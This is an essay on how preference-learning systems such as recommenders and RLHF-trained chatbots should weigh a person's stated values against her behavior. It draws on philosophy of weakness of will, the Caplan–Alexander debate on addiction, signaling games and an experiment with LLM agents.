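# Costs of treating every gap between words and behavior as lying in preference learning

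## What a preference learner does when words and behavior disagree

A preference learner is a system that estimates what a person wants from her words, her choices or both, and then acts on the estimate. Examples include video and news recommenders, some household robots, and chatbots that learn from human ratings. The range of usable evidence has widened over the years. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) lists demonstrations, comparisons between options, and even pushing a robot away or switching it off. The system uses such evidence to infer a reward function, a numerical score of how much the person wants each possible outcome.

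Suppose Ana watches three hours of video every evening but tells her recommender that she wants to watch one. Her stated value (what she says she wants, or thinks she should do) is one hour. Her revealed preference is three hours, if we assume that choices show what people want. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) credits this idea to Samuelson's 1938 work. The difference between her stated value and her revealed preference is a say-do gap.

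Words and behavior often disagree. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied Americans aged 18 to 24 who get news from social media, comparing the posts they said they valued with the posts they engaged with in a mock feed. Of the 38 people who passed the other screening steps, only four showed no gap. The online sample was small, but nobody in this field seems to doubt the general finding.

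Requests like Ana's are also becoming common. Since June 2026, Instagram users have been able to type in topics they want more or less of and see the change across the whole app (*Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm*, 2025, a page the company keeps updating). Facebook followed in October with a chatbot prompt for adding or removing interests (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). But the daily time limit in *User Control*, Meta's list of such settings, only sends a reminder, so Ana can change what she sees during her three hours more easily than she can change how long she spends. The example therefore assumes that her recommender also takes requests about hours and can act on them by ending autoplay or suggesting less.

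### Why Ana might say one and watch three

Ana could be lying. Misreporting means stating a value you don't hold to change what the learner does, and she may have worked out that a modest-sounding request gets her better videos. Her answer could also be meant for other people. Instagram lets users show friends their list of interests, so they have a decent reason to list architecture and leave out celebrity divorces.

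Weakness of will, which philosophers also call akrasia, means acting against one's own judgment of what is best. It explains the same evenings without any lie. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) traces the complaint back to Paul's letter to the Romans and notes that Kleinberg and colleagues have modeled it as a split between two selves. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016), which presents a learner that models temptation, illustrates the mechanism with money. A person whose impatience is strongest for immediate rewards takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. When day 30 arrives, she switches and takes the $100. Similarly, when Ana plans her evening at breakfast, the episodes are hours away and one hour looks right. At ten at night the next episode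 is an immediate reward, so she keeps watching.

The two explanations can fit the same case equally well. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021), Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may have said it to impress her friends, or she may mean to eat better but keep giving in.

Ana may also have changed her mind last Sunday. Her three hours would then be an average over months and her one hour a new decision, so the average would be out of date and the two would not really conflict. Recommenders complicate this, because they can change preferences as well as record them. *Solutions to preference manipulation* points out that when a system keeps retraining on its users, it becomes difficult to know whether the system has learned about them, whether they have changed, or whether it has taught them to behave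 in ways that suit its objective.

She may also misjudge her own habits, as people often do. *Likes and impulsivity* compared people's guesses about their phone use with their actual screen time, and found that 71% guessed too high, 17% too low, and only 12% gave a range that contained the true figure. *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* cites a meta-analysis in which fewer than 10% of such guesses came within 5% of the logged time. Averages look more accurate than individual guesses. The 495 adolescents in *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* put their social media use over the past year at an average of 1.44 hours, while the tracking app recorded 1.64. When asked again after the tracking, they reported 1.63.

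A mistake about the present can distort a wish about the future because people often state wishes relative to what they think they do now. If Ana believes she watches an hour and a half each evening and asks for "one hour," she may want to cut her viewing by a third. She actually watches three hours, so that cut would leave two.

Obstacles are easy to overlook in a viewing log. Ana might prefer an evening class that her town does not offer. Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016), in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, mention that a lack of meaningful alternatives can drive behavior, and *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) accounts for this by defining a person's considered preferences as the choices she would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. The available options can greatly affect what a person chooses. A co-author of *Recommendation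 and Temptation* once ordered a DVD of "Lawrence of Arabia", kept it for four months and returned it unwatched, then finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight.

Last, the statement itself may be badly worded. "One hour" could mean on weeknights, or one hour of short clips with films not counted. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants in a workshop with staff from seven platforms had often found significant differences between asking users whether a post makes them angry and asking whether it would make people angry. Statements also leave things out. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the interests that 698 news readers had declared with what they clicked. For 77% of the readers, the category they clicked most was among their declared interests, but the overlap between declared and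 top-clicked categories averaged only 0.23 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Most of those readers had told the truth about their main interest but had not listed the rest.

The viewing record alone can't show which of these explanations is right for Ana. She might watch three hours an evening because she wants to, or she might want to watch only one and give in every night. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that for any behavior and any reward function, some way of planning would produce that behavior from that reward function. Without an assumption about how rational Ana is, her record therefore doesn't rule out any preference.

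### The strict rule

A designer therefore has to add an assumption. The strict rule assumes that every gap between words and behavior is a lie, so it ignores the statement. Taken literally, it would throw out nearly everything anyone says, since nobody's stated hours match the log to the minute. A usable version has to allow for rounding, and four quantities define it.

- b is the behavioral estimate, what the learner would conclude from Ana's choices alone.
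- s is her stated value.
- w is the weight on words, the share of the distance from b to s that the learner moves. It lies between 0 and 1.
- t is the tolerance, the largest difference between s and b that the learner does not count as a lie.

If s and b differ by at most t, the learner's estimate is b + w(s − b). If they differ by more than t, the estimate is b.

A statement can therefore shift the estimate away from b by at most w times t. If s and b differ by no more than t, the estimate moves by w times their difference. If they differ by more than t, it doesn't move. The shift reaches its maximum only when s and b differ by exactly t.

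With b = 3 hours, w = 0.4 and t = 0.5 hours, the most Ana can gain is 0.2 hours, or twelve minutes. The table compares the strict rule with a learner that gives words the same weight but has no cut-off.

| Ana says she wants | Estimate with no cut-off | Estimate under the strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2.75 hours | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 2.5 hours | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2.4 hours | 2.76 | 3.0 |
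| 2 hours | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 1 hour | 2.2 | 3.0 |

The learner therefore makes a small correction when a person says roughly what her behavior already shows, and ignores anything more surprising. Raising w helps little, because even at w = 1, where the learner takes every statement it accepts at face value, the correction cannot exceed t, half an hour. Repeating the request every night does not help Ana either, because b comes from the viewing record, which her statements don't change. To bring the estimate down to one hour, she would first have to cut her viewing to 1.2 hours and then ask for 0.7, by which point she would hardly need the recommender's help.

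Researchers who model how opinions spread use a rule of the same form. *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (2007) surveys models in which each agent averages its opinion only with those within a fixed distance of its own. One of the two main models has a second parameter for how far an agent moves. That parameter affects only how fast opinions settle, because agents meet repeatedly and their positions shift each time. Ana's b does not change when she speaks, so w has a lasting effect. These models also give distant opinions no influence without treating them as lies.

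### The milder practice of trusting behavior more

Ten years ago, Ekstrand and Willemsen listed "ignoring preference when it disagrees with behavior" among the trends in recommender design. They did not describe designers as accusing users of anything. They gave two readings of a say-do gap, that the user does not understand her true desires or that she is unhappy with her behavior and may wish to change it. Whatever reason a designer gives for discarding the statement, the calculation is the same as under the strict rule.

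Large platforms now mostly do something milder. They rank chiefly by predicted engagement (clicks, likes, watch time) and add other signals. Five of the seven platforms in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe said they already used surveys about individual items, typically by training a model to predict how a user would answer. This gives behavior more weight than words, perhaps far more, but a large gap does not make the system ignore the words. Research systems do the same in a simpler form. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) tests a learner that adds the reward it infers from traces of a person's past behavior to a separately specified reward multiplied by a fixed number, with no cut-off for large gaps. The paper acknowledges that the two rewards conflict and describes the sum as a simple way to trade them off.

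Both practices usually favor behavior over words, so the difference between them is easy to miss. The milder one moves the estimate by w times the whole gap, so a bigger disagreement produces a bigger correction. Even with a weight of 0.1, a learner without a cut-off would estimate 2.8 hours when Ana says she wants one, which is what she actually wants. The strict rule never moves the estimate further than that, even with a weight of 0.4.

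A learner can also leave open how much weight a person gives to each goal. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe an assistant booking a flight for Alice, who says she wants the shortest trip but has usually picked cheaper ones. The options run from nine hours for $1 to one hour for $9. The strict rule would buy the nine-hour ticket, but they propose that the assistant keep every trade-off between price and flight time open and check with her before it books.

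### Whose outcome the estimate changes

How much harm a false statement can do depends on whom the result affects. A personal learner's estimate for a person affects only what that person gets. Ana's recommender is personal, so if she lies about wanting one hour, she is the one who gets the shorter evening. A pooled learner combines many people's reports into one outcome for all of them, so a false report can change what everyone else gets.

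Chatbot training pools many people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the better of two outputs. The developer fits a reward model to their picks, then trains the chatbot further to produce outputs that score well. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) observe that when the picks come from diverse sources, this process aggregates preferences in an opaque or flawed way. They also ask how the judgments people express relate to their actual preferences, which is Ana's problem repeated for each rater.

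Social media is an intermediate case. Cunningham and colleagues write that users often report or block content strategically to push it down for others, and that some platforms respond by capping such signals or by scoring how far to trust each user. Meta tells users that tapping the X on a Facebook post hides it and trains its systems to deliver fewer posts like it, and a 2022 Facebook analysis describes feeding such taps into a model that predicts dislike and helps rank posts. A person who hides a post just to tidy her own feed may therefore also slightly affect what other people see.

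There are three views on how the learner should treat Ana's stated preference for one hour. The first is that it should go by her behavior and keep its estimate at three hours a night. Spending that time is stronger evidence, on this view, than a statement that takes little effort to make. The second is that it should go by her endorsed values, which are the values she stands by on reflection, whether or not she lives up to them. On this view, if Ana stands by the one hour, the learner should help her get there. The third is that the gap has several possible causes that call for different responses, so the learner should weigh how likely each one is before deciding how far to move its estimate.

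## The case for believing behavior over words

People who would leave Ana's estimate at three hours don't have to think badly of her, since few of the reasons for doing so require her to be lying. Some think that nobody acts against a judgment they sincerely hold. Others think that people know themselves poorly, that talking takes too little effort to count for much, or just that choices predict better than descriptions do.

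### Whether anyone can sincerely judge one thing best and do another

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates rejects most people's view that a man can have knowledge and still be governed by passion, pleasure, pain, love or fear (Perseids translation). He says that nobody who knows of a better course, or even believes there is one, will continue on his present course (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will*, 2008). He later explains what people call being overcome by pleasure as a kind of ignorance, because they have measured the pleasures and pains wrongly (Perseids).

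On this account, when Ana reaches for the next episode at ten at night, she thinks watching it is best. Her judgment at breakfast may have been sincere, but she no longer holds it. Roache defends the same position today in *There is no such thing as weak will*, using the example of the snooze button. Someone who hits it values sleep most at that moment, and what she values at other times has no bearing on what she does then.

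Socrates' argument gives the strict rule only limited support. It is a reason to doubt that Ana is weak-willed, but not a reason to think that her evening choices are good for her or that she lied at breakfast. If she misjudges what is good for her at ten every night, her three hours record that mistake, and a recommender that follows the record will repeat it.

R. M. Hare, a twentieth-century moral philosopher, reached a similar conclusion from the meaning of words like "ought". His argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, runs roughly like this:

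1. The function of a judgment such as "I ought to stop after an hour" is to guide conduct.
2. To guide conduct, a judgment has to entail an answer to the question "What shall I do?"
3. No description of the world answers that question. Only a command to oneself does, such as "Let me stop now."
4. Anyone who accepts a judgment must also accept what it entails, so accepting the "ought" involves accepting the command.
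5. Sincerely accepting a command to oneself involves carrying it out, if the time for it has come and one is physically and psychologically able.

So, for Hare, if Ana is able to stop after an hour and keeps watching, she doesn't really think she ought to stop. His claim is stronger than the familiar advice to judge people by what they do. He holds that this conclusion follows logically from the fact that she could stop and didn't, so her behavior is more than unusually good evidence of what she thinks.

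Hare argues that there is some built-in link between judging and acting. Without one, thinking an act best and not doing it would be no stranger than thinking one stone the roundest in the area and picking up another. But most people do find it strange when someone doesn't do what they think best. We tend to ask whether the person really meant it, and Hare's link would explain why.

Hare must then explain the apparent cases of weak will, which he does in two ways. The person may have been unable to act otherwise, like Medea, whom he considers helpless against her emotions. Or the person may have used "ought" in what he calls an inverted-commas sense, meaning only that most people, or the people whose opinions count, would say she ought to do it. This second explanation is about as close as the philosophical argument comes to the strict rule. Ana's "I should only watch an hour" would then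 be a report of respectable opinion about television, but repeating such an opinion out of habit isn't misreporting.

The fifth step also depends on timing, because Hare's test applies only when the moment to act has come, and Ana speaks at breakfast about the evening. Her behavior at ten is evidence of her judgment at ten. To call her breakfast statement a lie, a designer would have to assume that her judgment stays the same all day, and temptation makes that doubtful.

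Many philosophers think Hare gets the facts wrong. J. L. Austin described a dinner where dessert is an ice cream bombe, cut into one segment per guest, and he takes two. He doesn't lose control or snatch at the dish. "We often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse," he wrote. He could have stopped at one segment, and nothing suggests that the principles he broke about sharing were other people's rather than his own.

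In 1970, Donald Davidson tried to keep the link between judgment and action while accommodating Austin's point. He distinguished the judgment that one act is better *all things considered*, which is relative to the reasons a person has weighed, from the outright judgment that it is better. Ana can judge that stopping is better all things considered, fail to reach the outright judgment, and watch another episode. If Davidson is right, both her statement about the reasons and her choice are sincere.

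The skeptic can still reasonably ask, as Tenenbaum does in *Akrasia and Irrationality*, why a person's assent to a judgment should be better evidence of what she thinks than her behavior is. Perhaps she changes her mind as the temptation gets close and changes it back afterwards. Her statements would then describe what she thinks only when she is away from the temptation. If this happened in every case, nobody would ever act against her own judgment.

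Tenenbaum answers with the example of a divorce lawyer who knows risqué stories about a famous client. The lawyer knows that gossiping would be unfair to the client and could end a career, and has resisted the temptation many times. At a party, the lawyer tells one of the stories and immediately regrets it. If this was a change of mind, the lawyer abandoned a settled judgment for recognizably bad reasons, without learning anything new, and returned to it a minute later. That would be no less irrational than weakness of will, and it is a more complicated explanation. This seems right to me only for judgments like the lawyer's, which rest on good reasons and remain stable.

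 A wish that Ana typed into a settings page on a whim would not qualify.

Another argument for believing behavior is that people understand little about their own minds. Ana's description of herself is a model of Ana, and her behavior is what the model describes. When a model of anything else predicts badly, we correct the model, and by this argument we should do the same with self-descriptions. On this view, Ana is mistaken about herself, much as most people are about their screen time, rather than lying or weak-willed.

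That argument is reasonable for forecasts. If Ana had predicted that she would watch for an hour and then watched for three, the log would show that she was wrong. But she was describing what she wants, and failing to get what she wants doesn't show that she didn't want it. A smoker can likewise want to quit and still light another cigarette.

### Caplan, Alexander and the gun-to-the-head test

Hare's argument leaves open the possibility that Ana might be unable to stop, which a defender of the strict rule would like to rule out. The economist Bryan Caplan offers a way to find out in *The Economics of Szasz* (2006). He defends Thomas Szasz, a psychiatrist who called mental illness a myth, using two basic concepts from the economics of consumer choice. *Constraints* are what a person is able to do, and *preferences* are what she wants to do, given those constraints.

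Flu mostly constrains what a person can do. Someone with 24 hours to divide between walking and resting can cover less ground when ill, however much she wants to walk. Caplan argues that an alcoholic, by contrast, can do everything a sober person can but has an unusually strong preference for alcohol over other goods, including career and family.

Bryan Caplan proposes the gun-to-the-head test for cases where it is unclear whether a person can't or won't act differently. The test changes only the person's incentives and checks whether the behavior changes. A paralyzed man won't walk even at gunpoint, because he is unable to. But if a drinker stops when someone points a gun at him, then he could have stayed sober before and preferred to drink.

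Nobody runs this experiment, but Caplan cites evidence from milder incentives. Demand studies normally find that people buy less of a hard drug when its price rises. When programs pay heavy users of alcohol and drugs to abstain, a high percentage quit outright for a moderate sum. When psychiatric wards reward patients with tokens they can exchange for things like snacks and magazines, the patients have better hygiene, make fewer threats and even engage in less delusional talk.

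Caplan doubts drinkers who say they want to stop. He argues that few alcoholics will admit their priorities, because professing regret and a wish to change is "an excellent way to deflect social and legal sanctions".

The case for the strict rule looks strongest when this is combined with Hare's argument. If Ana would turn off the screen after an hour for $100, she is able to stop. Hare allowed only two explanations for acting against a professed judgment, inability and insincerity, so by his account she never sincerely held the judgment. Caplan adds a motive for professing it anyway.

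Caplan doesn't go that far. He allows that a model of divided selves, or of impatience that peaks when a reward is close, might fit a moderate drug user who says he wants to quit. He denies that it fits the hard-core addict, who only wants others to leave him alone with his habit. This concession is bigger than it looks, because the moderate user, like Ana, has a gap between his words and his behavior, while an addict who wants to keep using and says so does not.

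Caplan also does not dismiss all testimony from people with something to gain. Discussing patients who report hallucinations, he writes that a claim deserves more weight if the person shows no inclination to distort the truth elsewhere. Under the strict rule, that record of honesty would not count.

#### Alexander's replies

In *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness*, a 2015 reply on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes a man who drinks for years, gets sober, and goes to Alcoholics Anonymous three times a week for three years. Then the man has a terrible day and binges. He is so ashamed that he attempts suicide, and after doctors revive him he goes back to his meetings. If he only ever wanted to drink, he has kept up an absurdly elaborate pretense to cover one night that probably nobody would have blamed him for.

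The man's several hundred evenings at Alcoholics Anonymous are also behavior, and they suggest that he would rather not drink. Someone who counts only the binge as his revealed preference has already decided which of his actions to believe.

Alexander also thinks that the concession about the moderate user gives up 99.9% of the argument, since most people with mental or substance use disorders want to be rid of them or at least to ease the worst parts. The 99.9% is rhetorical, but he reports that about 95% of people who see an outpatient psychiatrist go by choice.

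In 2020, Caplan replied that "I have a disease" is such a convenient excuse that heavy drinkers offer it without experiencing it as deception. He compares them to people who say they can't come to a party when they mean they don't want to. People routinely say this to avoid unpleasantness, without checking whether it's accurate. He adds that people often wish they had different preferences, but that this doesn't make their actual preferences diseases. He is also skeptical of models that divide a person into several selves. If such models mattered much in practice, he argues, stickK.com, a site for people who want to bind themselves to their goals, would be a tech giant.

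This position is better than the one about deflecting sanctions, but it supports the strict rule much less. A drinker who doesn't experience his excuse as deception isn't misreporting. A drinker who says he wishes he had different preferences is telling the truth if he does wish it, and "I want to watch one hour" could easily be a wish of that kind. Caplan gives reasons to discount such statements when predicting what people will do, which is a separate question from whether to help them get the preferences they wish for.

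His point about sanctions also applies only where there are sanctions. He asks readers to imagine a society that treated people with his personality harshly unless they called themselves libertarians. He is right that it would then be reasonable to wonder whether he was one. But Ana's recommender can't punish her. Unless her friends can see her settings, it is hard to say what trouble she avoids by asking for one hour.

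#### What the test measures

Alexander's second reply, *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych* (Slate Star Codex, 2020), disputes the test itself. He once had a form of shingles that made him itch terribly. With a gun to his head, he would have sat on his hands rather than scratch, so by Caplan's test the illness was a new preference for scratching. He proposes separating *goals*, which a person endorses having, from *urges*, which she would rather not have. Behavior follows whichever is stronger at the time. A gun changes the outcome by adding a huge new motive on one side, so we learn little from it about what happens when there is no gun.

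His numbers illustrate the problem. Let G be the strength of a drinker's goal of staying sober, U the strength of the urge to drink, and T the strength of the motive that a threat adds. He drinks when nobody threatens him, so U is greater than G. He stays sober at gunpoint, so G + T is greater than U. Suppose two drinkers each have U = 200. One sincerely wants to stop and has G = 100, while the other only pretends to and has G = 0. A threat that adds 9,999 stops both of them. The test shows that both could stop under threat, but not which one sincerely wanted to.

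A smaller payment, worth 150, would distinguish the two better because it stops the sincere drinker but not the pretender. But it would also stop a pretender whose urge was only 100, so the observer has to know the strength of the urge beforehand. Caplan's evidence about moderate payments therefore fits both people who already partly want to quit and people with mild urges and no wish to quit, though it would be odd to attribute a mild urge to a heavy user.

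The line between able and unable is also hard to draw. In *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, Alexander imagines that he normally gives up running after 5 kilometers. A demon threatens to kill him unless he keeps going, and he runs in mounting agony until he collapses between 7.1 and 7.2 kilometers. Under a strict division, he merely preferred not to run the first 7.1 kilometers and became unable only at the end, even though the difficulty was of the same kind throughout. Caplan had insisted that the two categories cover everything, since a person either wanted to do a thing or had to. Even if they do, Hare's argument depends on whether Ana was psychologically able to stop on an ordinary day, when nobody was offering her $100.

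### Making false statements expensive

A designer could accept all this and still favor the strict rule as a deterrent. If people can gain by professing values they don't live by, some will, and then there is little reason to trust anyone's stated values. Jeffers and Schaefer (2025) use a simple game in *The Function of Hypocrisy Norms* to argue that people condemn hypocrites for this reason.

A vegan organization has a comfortable job to fill. An applicant is either a committed vegan or a meat-eater, and the employer can't tell which. Either type can claim to be vegan or to eat meat. The applicant gets a payoff of 1 if hired and 0 if not. The employer gets 1 for hiring a vegan, 0 for hiring a meat-eater, and some amount *a* between 0 and 1 for hiring nobody.

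First suppose that applicants can say anything without penalty. If claiming to be vegan gets people hired, meat-eaters will claim it too, because they get 1 if hired and 0 if not. Everyone then gives the same answer, so the employer learns nothing from it. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium. The employer can rely only on the share of committed vegans among applicants, *p*. Hiring someone at random is worth *p* on average, so the employer hires only if *p* is greater than *a*, and some of the people hired will be meat-eaters.

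Now let the community punish anyone whose professed values don't match her real ones, at a cost of *c*. The applicant's payoffs, if the employer believes what she says, become:

| Applicant | Professes veganism and gets the job | Admits to eating meat and doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Committed vegan | 1 | −c |
| Meat-eater | 1 − c | 0 |

If *c* is less than 1, the meat-eater still gains by lying. If *c* is greater than 1, lying leaves her worse off, so she admits to eating meat. The two types then give different answers, and the employer can believe both. If *c* is exactly 1, she has no reason to prefer either answer, so either outcome is possible.

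The community won't catch everyone, so *c* is an expected penalty. If it catches one false speaker in ten, the punishment has to be more than ten times as bad as the job is good. Punishing people also burdens those who do it, which is why Jeffers and Schaefer don't recommend raising *c* without limit.

This reasoning in some ways suits a preference learner better than a village. Ana's recommender logs every minute she watches on it, so a false statement about her viewing is very likely to be caught. The game also gives a reason for the strict rule's cut-off. Jeffers and Schaefer observe that we don't let hypocrites' good words make up for their bad actions, and argue that moral talk would become empty if we did. A learner without a cut-off lets words make up for actions, so it rewards exaggeration.

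However, the strict rule doesn't impose the penalty the game requires. If the recommender ignores a liar's statement, she neither gains nor loses anything, which corresponds to a *c* of exactly 1. To raise *c* above 1, a designer would have to add a punishment, such as also ignoring her next ten requests. A defender of the rule may reply that a *c* of 1 is enough, because a lie does no damage if nobody acts on it.

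The more serious difficulty is that the game assumes honest people rarely lapse. Jeffers and Schaefer write that an honest speaker has no intention of violating the principle she professes, so her chance of punishment is "basically 0". A footnote allows for changed intentions, mistakes and false accusations. But a committed vegan who gives in and eats bacon one night is honest, and the community will punish her along with the liars. The game has no type for sincere people who lapse. It separates sincere people from insincere ones only if sincere people nearly always do what they say, and the dispute over say-do gaps is about whether they do.

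### Choices compared with written instructions

The most practical argument for behavior is that it works better. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested this with 267 American adults. Each person first made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. Then, while still able to see those choices, they wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between lotteries for them. Finally, everyone made 13 new choices, and Ellis and Huang counted how many an agent could predict.

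One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, got a person's first 13 choices, and another got the written instructions. Other versions got less information, or a description that Claude had written from the 13 choices.

| What the agent had to go on | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
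| Claude's description of the person's choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Agents given a person's choices scored three percentage points higher than agents given instructions. An agent that knew nothing about the person already scored 65%, so instructions added only six points, while choices added nine. Two choices were enough to match the instructions, provided they came from the harder questions or from those designed to expose departures from standard economic theory.

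Choices predicted better than instructions for 46% of people, but instructions predicted better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. People were also poor judges of which would serve them better. When Ellis and Huang asked them to pick an agent, 56% picked the better one in cases where one did better, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. So a designer can't decide whether to trust Ana's words or her record by asking her.

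Lying is a poor explanation for why the instructions did worse. The agents' choices could determine a person's bonus, so anyone who misdescribed her taste for risk could end up with bets she didn't want on her own money. Ellis and Huang attribute most of the gap to the difficulty of putting preferences into text. People wrote 239 characters on average, while Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 and did about as well as the choices themselves. Text could therefore convey the information, but most people didn't manage to write it down. Results also depended on which model wrote the descriptions. GPT-5.4 scored only 71% with its own descriptions and 74% with Claude's.

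The result is good evidence for giving behavior more weight, but it also counts against treating a gap between words and behavior as proof of a lie. The people had every reason to be accurate, yet what they said matched their later choices less well than their earlier choices did.

The lottery experiment is also limited because Ellis and Huang scored both agents by how well they predicted later choices, so the test could favor words only if those words predicted behavior. That is reasonable for lotteries, where few people have a habit they are trying to break. Ellis and Huang leave for future research the cases where temptation or a wish to look good makes people's choices differ from their words, and note that a person's true preferences may then be unclear. Ana's viewing record is probably a better guide to which detective series she will enjoy than any description she could write, but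 the experiment didn't test whether a record like hers can show that she wants to watch three hours every night.

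## The case for heeding values people fail to live up to

People who would help Ana cut down to one hour accept that she keeps watching more than that. They think a value she endorses has authority over a habit, so anyone acting for her should serve the value when the two conflict. Her statement matters because it is usually the best evidence of what she endorses. It can be false or careless, so this view doesn't require a learner to obey everything she types.

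### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt gave the view its best-known form in a 1971 article, "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". He starts by observing that people have desires about their desires. Ana's desire to see the next episode is a first-order desire, because it is about television. If she wishes she didn't have it, that wish is a second-order desire. Frankfurt cares most about *second-order volitions*, in which a person wants a certain desire to be the one she acts on. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture handout gives the example of wanting to want to concentrate on one's work.

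Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants a drug and also wants not to take it. He would rather act on the second desire, but he takes the drug. In a passage quoted in course notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt says this man can meaningfully claim that "a force other than his own" moves him. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has the same two desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. A third is glad to be addicted.

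All three addicts may take the same dose every day, leaving identical records. The obvious way to tell them apart is to ask them. But a learner following the strict rule would count the unwilling addict's statement that he wants to stop as a lie, and treat him like the man who is glad to be addicted. For Frankfurt, this erases something fundamental. Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* explains that he thinks nobody counts as a person without second-order volitions.

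It isn't obvious why the second-order desire should have more authority, since it is still only a desire, and Ana could have picked hers up from a magazine article about screen time. Gary Watson's version of the view, as Callard (2018) describes it in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, separates the system that motivates a person from the system that judges which of her desires have value. On this view, the authority comes from a judgment Ana can give reasons for. The recommender therefore has more reason to follow "One hour, because I'm exhausted at work" than a vague sense that television is bad for people.

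In a 2007 post, "Self-deception: Hypocrisy or Akrasia?", Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, considers someone who says she wants to become more rational but keeps behaving as irrationally as before. To call her a hypocrite, we have to assume that her impulses are her real self and her avowed judgments are a front. Yudkowsky argues against this assumption, which he considers a contestable moral judgment. If it were right, he adds, we ought to rename weakness of will "strength of will", because the real self would be getting its way. He thinks we can just as well side with the part of her that wants to improve.

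This shows that a designer who uses behavior to decide which part of Ana is real has taken a moral position as well as used data. Choosing the part that speaks would be just as contestable. Caplan is willing to take the designer's position for many people, since he attributes much talk about self-control to social desirability bias. *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* quotes him on this.

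*Urges vs. Goals*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, argues that people too often dismiss professed goals as being for show, when human brains are simply poor at connecting goals to the urges that would carry them out. For example, people are as bad at researching hospitals for themselves as they are for their parents. Nobody concludes that they don't mind dying, though a cynic might conclude that they don't care much about their parents. The post accepts that some professed goals are for show, and describes Sheila, who lives on money borrowed from friends and insists that she wants a job, but isn't trying very hard to get one.

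### Striving for a value one doesn't yet have

Frankfurt's unwilling addict already knows what he wants to be moved by, whereas Agnes Callard is interested in people who are still finding out. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017), she adopts a demanding account of valuing, in which a person has to believe something is good, respond to it emotionally, see it as giving her reasons to act, and feel that all of this is warranted. Callard believes that opera is valuable but wouldn't cross the Atlantic to hear it, so she doesn't value it in this sense. She uses the term *aspiration* for the work of acquiring a value one doesn't yet have.

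Her main example comes from her own life. In her early twenties she entered a doctoral program in classics. If asked what she hoped to gain, she would have said something vague about a fulfilling life. She was trying to come to like classics, so she struggled through thousands of pages of translation and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin.

Callard writes in her later work that an aspirant always strives to be further along than she is. Her behavior will therefore fall short of the value she professes until she acquires it, even when her effort is sincere. Eventual failure doesn't show that the effort was fake, either. Callard calls her own career as a classicist "brief and doomed", but readers of her account would not think she had been pretending.

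Suppose Ana tells her recommender she wants to learn to love slow, difficult films, then abandons most of them after twenty minutes. Under the strict rule, the recommender gives her detective series instead. On Callard's account, this looks like a serious mistake.

But Callard's account of aspiration probably doesn't cover Ana's request for one hour. Callard distinguishes aspiration from overcoming weakness of will and from *self-cultivation*, in which a person changes herself to serve a value she already has. Callard gave up vegetarianism, for instance, because she valued being a good guest and her relatives in Hungary kept cooking meat. If Ana wants shorter evenings because she already values sleep, she is either overcoming weakness of will or cultivating herself.

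The difference affects how far a learner should trust the wording of what people say they want. Ana can say exactly what she hopes to gain from more sleep, but an aspirant can't yet say what she will find in classics or slow films, so even a sincere statement from her specifies poorly what she wants. A system that took "a fulfilling life" as an instruction would have had little to go on. Aspiration is a good reason to keep offering Ana the films, but a weaker reason to follow her description of them exactly.

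### Huckleberry Finn and bad principles

Sometimes a person's habits are better than her principles. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly uses the term *inverse akrasia* for doing the right thing against one's own best judgment. Her example is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes, like everyone around him, that this amounts to stealing from Jim's owner. He searches for an excuse, finds none, and resolves to turn Jim in. When the chance comes, he can't do it, and he concludes that he is weak-willed and might as well stay a bad boy.

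A learner that gave Huck's avowed principle authority over his conduct would help him hand Jim over.

Arpaly thinks there is more to Huck's conduct than squeamishness, which is roughly how the philosopher Jonathan Bennett reads it. On the raft, Huck keeps noticing that Jim is a person much like himself, with the same language and superstitions, and at one point he is surprised to find himself apologizing to Jim. These perceptions move him even though he never turns them into a belief that slavery is wrong, and Arpaly calls him "a good boy with imperfect knowledge". Less dramatic cases are common, such as her example of a student who waves a copy of *Atlas Shrugged* and preaches selfishness, then loses sleep helping classmates.

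Sliwa (2016), in *Moral worth and moral knowledge*, argues that an act has moral worth only if the agent knows it is right. Huck lacks that knowledge, so on this account he earns no moral credit. That may be correct, but the learner still has to act on either Huck's words or his conduct.

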